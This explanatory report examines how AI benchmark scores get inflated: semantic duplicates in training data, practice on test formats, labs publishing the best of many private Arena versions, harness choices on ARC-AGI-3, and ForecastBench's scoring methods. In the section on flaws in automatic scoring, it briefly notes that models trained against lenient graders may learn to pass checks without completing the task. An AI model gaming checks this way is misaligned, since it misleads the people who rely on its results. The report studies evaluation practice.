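OpenAI had to infer what was in three models' training data from the text they could recite. When a developer publishes its training data, as Olmo 3's does, researchers can check directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They looked for *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach the model how to solve it.

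The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Standard filters would have removed very few of the duplicates:

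| Filter | Removed, CodeForces | Removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's filter (50 matching characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's filter (13 matching words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One of the duplicates is an exercise in flattening a nested list, a standard beginner's task that would be hard to keep out of any large collection of code. The search also relied on an AI judge that, in a check against human labels, wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. Because each test problem had hundreds of chances to match, that error rate could produce false matches, although a second model rechecked the pairs to reduce them. However, the judge also missed many real duplicates, and the search covered only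 a small part of the pretraining data.

Next, the researchers measured how duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, exact copies and reworded copies each added about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the half used in training and 9 on the other half, while reworded copies added 2 and 7. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, so the models seem to have learned something specific to each benchmark. However, one of the related benchmarks was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance.

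The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates. When they mixed in artificial duplicates at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. This shows how much a small share of duplicates could raise a score, but it doesn't measure any effect on published MuSR scores, because the researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in the real training data.

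These results also make leaked answers harder to distinguish from practice, because a reworded copy of one question can, like practice, help a model answer other questions in the same benchmark.

### Training on the test task

Some developers openly prepare their models for benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the makers of Qwen added question-and-answer material during pretraining, and that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by testing which mix scored best on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for selecting pretraining data to suit benchmarks. The method ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default trains on the top 10% of the text.

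Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for such practice by giving every model more of it: about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. To separate the effect of newer methods from that of more computing power, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used for pretraining, cₑ is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

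If practice really explained that lead, it should be possible to create the same lead artificially. The researchers therefore gave some of the older models the extra training and compared them with the same models without it:

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
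| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone was enough to reproduce the newer models' lead, and this artificial lead also disappeared when the models had equal practice. Memorized questions are a weaker explanation than practice for the MMLU result. When the researchers stopped listing the answer options and instead measured which answer each model gave the highest probability, the newer models' lead on MMLU shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. If those models had memorized the answers, they should have kept more of their lead. They seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

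Two later studies support the general finding. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal practice for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before practice and about 88% after (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from uneven preparation. The study shares two authors with the original one, and the largest model it tested has only 14 billion parameters.

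Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, let models trained to reason step by step practice on the benchmark's own questions. The models received no correct answers apart from one solved example. Each model answered each question several times, and the training rewarded the answer it gave most often. Before this practice, math-trained versions of a Qwen model outscored the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared.

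The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model and kept its lead. This suggests that some training adds ability that a short round of practice cannot. The other models' training may also have taught them real skills, which the base model might then have learned from the practice.

Giving every model the same practice removes an unfair advantage, but the test then measures how good a model could become at a task, while most people want to know how good it is already. This method also requires retraining every model, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading commercial ones. The evidence therefore comes from smaller, open models, and nobody has shown how much practice contributes to the scores of today's best systems.

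### Evidence against heavy overfitting

Several attempts to rebuild a famous benchmark have found less overfitting than critics expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

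Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to the new images being slightly harder, and concluded that years of reusing the same test had done little damage. Models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. If researchers had caused the fall by tuning their models to the old images, improvements on the old test should have brought smaller improvements on the new one, but they brought larger ones.

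Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write a new test, GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of the school math test GSM8K. To check the match, they showed participants four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k and asked them to pick out the new one. The participants succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, showed signs of overfitting to GSM8K, but the strongest models scored only slightly lower on GSM1k.

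*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a newer paper on school math, supports this. It gave top models from 2026 1,000 questions, made from 100 problems with ten different sets of numbers each, and describes the test as saturated. Adding distracting information caused the models trouble mainly where it made the question ambiguous.

The evidence is less reassuring for coding benchmarks than for school math. SWE-bench Verified had clear leaks, and results on the altered coding tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* may be a sign of overfitting in two recent models. Part of the difference may be that top models can now easily solve school math problems without having memorized the answers.

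GSM1k, like any new test in a familiar format, can't detect practice on GSM8K-style questions. This is a practical concern because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of MuSR helped just as much with the other half. The rebuilt tests are still good evidence that the strongest models had not simply memorized the old questions.

### Remedies other than forecasting

The oldest remedy is to keep the test questions secret. This prevents direct leaks while the questions stay secret, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it delays saturation. A model can still be trained on the source documents for the questions or on similar questions. Developers who submit many versions of a model to the same secret test can also use the scores to choose which changes to keep, and so tune the model to questions they have never seen.

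Other benchmarks keep replacing their questions. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, and LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem was published, so testers can count only those published after a model's knowledge cutoff. This prevents leaks through training if the cutoff is correct and the new question isn't a lightly edited old one. The questions lose this protection when developers train their next models on newer data, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones. A model with web access might also find a published answer during the test.

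New questions do little to offset practice if their format is familiar. A developer can train a model on years of old contest problems before testing it on this month's. Angulo and colleagues recommend changing the names, numbers and irrelevant details in questions and reporting how much the score changes. This can reveal a model that relies on a familiar pattern, but not one that has become good at the format in general.

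First Proof, a mathematics project, uses problems that have never been public. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes its second round, whose results came out in June 2026. Ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. The organizers ran four AI systems on the problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the proofs. In a trial round in February, anyone could try the problems with any system, and nobody could verify that the systems had worked without human help.

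The best system, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems. It used ChatGPT to write proofs and three chatbots to check and improve them. Only publicly available models could take part, so the results did not include the strongest systems at the time.

This design comes close to ruling out leaked answers. It still relies on secrecy, because the people who set the problems know the solutions, whereas nobody knows the answer to a live forecasting question. Each round also uses up ten unpublished results and needs dozens of experts. With so few problems, a single proof changes a score by 10 points.

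First Proof did not prevent models from drawing on closely related work. Several systems solved one problem by adapting the proof of a similar result, and some copied phrases from the earlier paper without citing it. Adapting a proof may be acceptable in a test of whether AI can prove new theorems, since mathematicians do this too, but it is weaker evidence of original thinking.

Developers could also still practice before the test. The ETH team asked mathematicians for problems to tune its system on and received 30 within days. Developers of forecasting systems can practice on far more questions, because thousands have already resolved.

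## How labs select, configure and report their scores

Labs can also raise a score through selection and reporting, without leaked answers or extra practice. They have a commercial incentive to do so, but that doesn't show that a particular lab meant to mislead anyone.

### Publishing the best of several versions

Every benchmark score contains some luck. If a lab tests several equally good versions of a model, some will score above their true level, and the lab gains by publishing the highest score. Suppose N versions all have the same true score μ, and luck moves each measured score by a normally distributed amount with standard error SE. The expected best score is then:

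E[best] = μ + m(N) × SE

Here m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table converts it into points on Arena, the leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. A standard error of 5 points is realistic for a model with a few thousand votes, and 11 points for a model with about a thousand.

| Versions tested | m(N) | Expected lift, SE of 5 points | Expected lift, SE of 11 points |
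|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

With the larger standard error, a lab that tests 27 identical versions of a model with a true rating of 1,400 can expect the best one to score about 1,422. In March 2026, the best models of four leading companies spanned a range of 22 points.

This kind of luck fades if the leaderboard keeps collecting votes. Suppose a model with a true rating of 1,400 shows 1,410 after 3,000 votes. If later votes match its true rating, another 3,000 bring the displayed rating down to about 1,405, and another 27,000 bring it down to about 1,401. On a fixed benchmark, a lucky score stays inflated until someone repeats the test.

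In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise adds another 10, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 14. The highest-rated of 27 versions would then score about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, and the other 14 points reflect a real preference among voters. That preference isn't gaming if the version's answers are more accurate. But if they are only friendlier or better laid out, the rating has risen by more than the ability most readers think it measures.

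The same arithmetic applies to any leaderboard that accepts several entries from one lab, including those for forecasting.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of this selection happens on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The data covered 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared unusually rarely.

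"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test many unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names and publish only the one they preferred. To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 matchups from January to March 2025 and recorded the models' answers to questions about their identity. They attributed 27 to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta models on Arena's image leaderboard brought its total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

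The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much any company gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, argues that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise can still move a model up four places if its developer can choose to publish the higher score.

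LMArena objects more convincingly to the study's simulations, pointing out that the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the noise in their own test. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table. The gain could be about twice as large for a model with only a thousand votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

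The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favored large companies. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as LMArena's system can handle. It also says it tested nine unreleased Cohere models in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this.

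### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers receive many of the prompts that Arena users send to their models, so a company whose models appear more often collects more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's matchups, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

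LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Most of the difference arises because the study lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight models (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training models on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that the result doesn't carry over to live human votes because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Arena rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but models that rank similarly on two tests won't necessarily gain equally on both from the same training. The experiment shows that companies with more Arena data have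 an opportunity to raise their scores by training on it, but not that any company did so.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions. Arena sends developers the results privately, and they may withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

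Arena has also tightened other rules. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. A developer that wants a rating before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. The study had found that 205 of the 243 models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing, although Arena had officially retired only 47.

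Under these rules, luck should have little effect on a settled rating, but developers can still use private results to choose the version voters like best.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models, rose to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it no better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which users couldn't get. Arena's operators responded that they had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as they had many other developers.

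The 27 private versions show that Meta tested extensively, but not why it ran so many or how it chose among them. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, and instead refers to one provider that tested 27 versions before releasing a model that ranked second.

The substitution is stronger evidence of intent than the number of versions. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and entered it on a leaderboard that rates conversation, though this doesn't prove that Meta wanted people to mistake it for the public model. The most direct evidence comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that he later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

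### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but only 70.3% in the standard harness.

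The two scores arose from a complaint by OpenAI. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% in July, and the company's researchers looked for the cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

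OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. The scores below come from ARC Prize's pages and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

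| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The model almost certainly achieved that score with an adapter, since it reached only 81.2% in the other setup.

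The harness largely determines whether this benchmark looks saturated. The last three models in the table score within 2.5 points of each other with adapters but more than 31 points apart without them. The order also changes, because Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it slightly with adapters.

The adapter arguably brings out ability the model already had, since customers can use the same memory features and a person playing the games would remember earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter also made the model about 3.7 times faster and cut its text by 49% on the games that both setups solved. The missing memory seems to have been a large handicap in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to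 "none".

But OpenAI looked for better settings because its score was low. If labs investigate only disappointing results, published scores will drift upwards even when each correction is reasonable. A harness for one company's models also makes them harder to compare with other companies' models. ARC Prize kept the standard version for this reason, and expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under those conditions.

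François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that a company didn't develop for the benchmark and that all its customers can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that different settings may make comparisons unequal, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

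By that standard, OpenAI's adapter is legitimate. The company clearly intended to raise its score, but it explained how it did so, and ARC Prize published both results. The 100% score is a fair measure of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but not evidence that the model is better than Claude Fable 5.2.

Comparing an adapter score with an older standard score is also misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

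### Which results a lab reports

Labs choose which benchmarks to include in a launch announcement and regularly drop old ones. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no published scores on MMLU or Math-500 for any of four leading models in August 2026. The omission is reasonable because both tests are close to saturation and a new score would reveal little, but it prevents a direct comparison with models such as India's Sarvam-105B, which scores 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on Math-500.

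Agarwal and Jain caution that when a score is missing, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have left the score out for strategic reasons. For example, EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. According to TNW, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than its predecessor on an economically weighted benchmark. A poor GDPval result would have given OpenAI a motive to leave it out, but nobody has shown that the model did poorly on GDPval.

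Labs can also choose among results on the same benchmark. OpenAI's draft announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter score at maximum reasoning effort. The launch page gives 99.9%, the best adapter score from any of the six effort levels. Using the best score instead of the maximum-effort score added 1.3 points, far less than the choice of harness did.

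Other figures changed after publication. Journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the launch page and found five altered metrics, as TNW reports:

- GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.
- Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the security test ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

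TNW writes that the changes mostly went in one direction, but its examples are more mixed. The first two briefly made GPT-6 Astra look better, while the third made the model's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark.

OpenAI responded that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes routine, and suggests that companies explain any revision to a published score. Readers can't tell from the edits alone which description fits. They would need OpenAI's records of every run, including those it didn't publish.

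### Tests that a lab pays for

A lab has a further advantage if it owns the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, while other models had solved less than 2%. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known about the funding.

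Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

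Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post. He wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it, because Epoch AI was still preparing the holdout set.

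Several commenters found the promise too narrow. A lab can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. This is the same kind of selection as on Arena, except that the lab can repeat it privately as often as it likes.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%, but its test differed from OpenAI's in several ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and its result covered 180 problems, while Epoch AI's covered 290. A better check would compare the same model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the holdout set.

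The contract required the secrecy. OpenAI could have used its access to tune its models, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Only OpenAI has privileged access to the problems, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also did very well on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, so high scores don't require such access.

Funding from a lab also doesn't guarantee a flattering result. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% on Tier 4. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI labs, but it lists its donors publicly and gives them no access to its private tasks.

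### Flaws in automatic scoring

Faults in the test itself can also make scores wrong. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it repaired 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 needed correction or removal.

Many such faults lower scores instead of inflating them. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 to one Tier 4 problem. There were 48 private problems at the time, so each was worth about 2 points. Connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems could have lowered Grok 4's score by up to 17 points, because Epoch AI generally counted such failures as wrong answers.

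Tests of AI agents have more parts that can fail, because a program has to judge a whole piece of work, not just a final answer. Some of the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, described earlier, rejected good solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

A grader that is too lenient can inflate scores without anyone intending it. When a program grades the training tasks, training rewards whatever passes the program's checks, so a model may learn to pass them without doing the whole task. It may then do the same on a benchmark with similar checks. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as signs that a lab knew about the fault and kept advertising the score.

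## How live forecasting tests are built and scored

Organizers of live forecasting tests must wait for events to happen and then compare models that may have answered different questions in different years. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes ForecastBench's code and data, so outsiders can see how it handles both problems.

### One round of ForecastBench

Every night an automatic system adds new questions to a question bank, updates their latest values, and removes those that have resolved or look poorly written. From platforms where people trade on events, Karger and colleagues chose questions with a lot of active trading, because these tend to be better written. Every two weeks the system draws 500 questions from the bank, half of each type:

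- *Market questions* come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give one probability for each question.
- *Dataset questions* come from templates that the system fills in with data on share prices, economic statistics, conflicts and Wikipedia records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

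Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out the timetable for entrants:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the due date | The system draws the questions and records current prices and data |
| Due date, 00:00 UTC | The institute publishes the questions |
| Due date, 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 1 day later | The institute publishes the forecasts |
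| About 2 weeks later | The first questions resolve |
| 50 days later | The entrant joins the main leaderboard |

The ten-day gap gives the institute time to survey human forecasters on the same questions when it wants a human comparison. AI teams get only 24 hours, which leaves less time for gaming and makes it impractical to fill in the answers by hand.

Each market question comes with the platform's price from the day of the draw, which is ten days old when forecasts are due. Forecasters can use this price freely, and it helps them a great deal. Dataset questions come with the latest value of the statistic and an explanation of what it measures.

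An entrant must answer at least 95% of the questions, and each missing answer counts as a forecast of 50%. Under the 2024 rules, a missing answer to a market question counted as the crowd's forecast instead. Most entrants do worse than the crowd, so many could have improved their scores by leaving those questions blank.

ForecastBench has three leaderboards. The Tournament leaderboard allows search tools, extra training and combinations of models. Its overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score, weighted equally. The Baseline leaderboard tracks progress in the models themselves, so it covers models that have no tools and aren't shown market prices. The preliminary leaderboard uses only dataset questions, and an entrant appears there once 225 of its forecasts have resolved, typically after about ten days.

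The institute chose the 50-day wait after studying how quickly rankings settle. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that market rankings level off at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Even then, only about 70% of the entrants in the top quarter stay there.

ForecastBench's rules are still changing. In 2024, each round had 1,000 questions, half of which asked about combinations of two events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced three changes for the autumn in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*: a new round of superforecaster forecasts, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. A quantile question asks for a value instead of a probability, such as the inflation rate that has a 95% chance of being higher than the actual rate. The institute also plans to retire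 the Baseline leaderboard, according to Dominus. The scores below predate these changes, and the superforecasters' scores are based on forecasts from July 2024.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

ForecastBench starts from the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1.

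Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows the average score she should expect for different reported probabilities, both under the rule that squares the difference and under a simpler rule that doesn't. Lower scores are better under both.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
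| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets her best expected Brier score by reporting 70%. If the score used the absolute error instead of the squared error, she would do best to report 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if honest reporting always gives the best expected score.

If the event's true probability is p, the expected Brier score has two parts:

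E[(f − o)²] = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the same for every forecaster, because even someone who knows the true probability can't know the outcome. It reaches 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and is close to zero for an event that is almost certain. The second part is the forecaster's own error.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw average Brier scores are misleading when forecasters answer different questions, because the scores depend partly on how uncertain the events are. Suppose model A forecasts events that each have a 95% chance of happening, and always gives them 80%. Model B forecasts events that each have a 60% chance, and always gives them 60%. A's expected Brier score is 0.07 and B's is 0.24. Lower scores are better, so A looks like the better forecaster even though only B's forecasts match the true probabilities.

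*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested forecasting systems on past ForecastBench questions and found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. It therefore compared systems on the same questions. A live leaderboard can't always do this, because a new model can't fairly answer questions whose outcomes are already public.

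For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench measures difficulty by how wrong the market was:

Adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

Here m is the market price on the due date. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. If the market prices equaled the true probabilities in the example above, A would average +0.0225 and B would average 0, so B would correctly rank ahead of A.

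The market price used for scoring is ten days newer than the one shown to forecasters. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found an average squared error of 0.0767 for the newer price and 0.0843 for the older one. A forecaster who relies on the older price is therefore compared with a more accurate one, although a system with web access can look up the current price.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a *two-way fixed effects* model:

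Squared error = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The model estimates both effects from all the forecasts together. A question counts as hard if forecasters who do well on other questions did badly on it. The model can compare forecasters who have no questions in common, such as GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, because other AI models answered some of each one's questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings become less certain when forecasters share few questions. The Baseline leaderboard uses the same method for market questions because its AI models have no access to market prices.

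The institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

The adjustment for market questions subtracts the market's full squared error, which favors forecasters whose questions happened to be hard for the market. Dominus found that when the market's squared error is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. The effect on the superforecasters is tiny. Correcting for their mix of questions would change their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a slight improvement.

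### From the adjusted score to the published index

An adjusted score of −0.0173 means little to most readers, so ForecastBench converts it to the *Brier Index*:

Index = (1 − √(adjusted score + anchor)) × 100

For market questions, the *anchor* is the market's average squared error on all resolved market questions. Adding it returns the score to the ordinary Brier scale. An index of 100 means perfect foresight, and a forecaster who always says 50% would get 50.

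The superforecasters' market score shows how this works. Thirty-nine of them made forecasts in July 2024, and by August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Dominus gives the figures for their median forecast:

1. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830.
2. The market's average squared error on the same questions was 0.1003.
3. The adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.
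4. Adding the anchor of 0.0769 gives a rescaled score of 0.0596.
5. The index is (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6.

These 57 questions were unusually hard for the market. The superforecasters beat the market on the questions they answered, but without the adjustment, their score of 0.0830 would look worse than the market's overall average of 0.0769.

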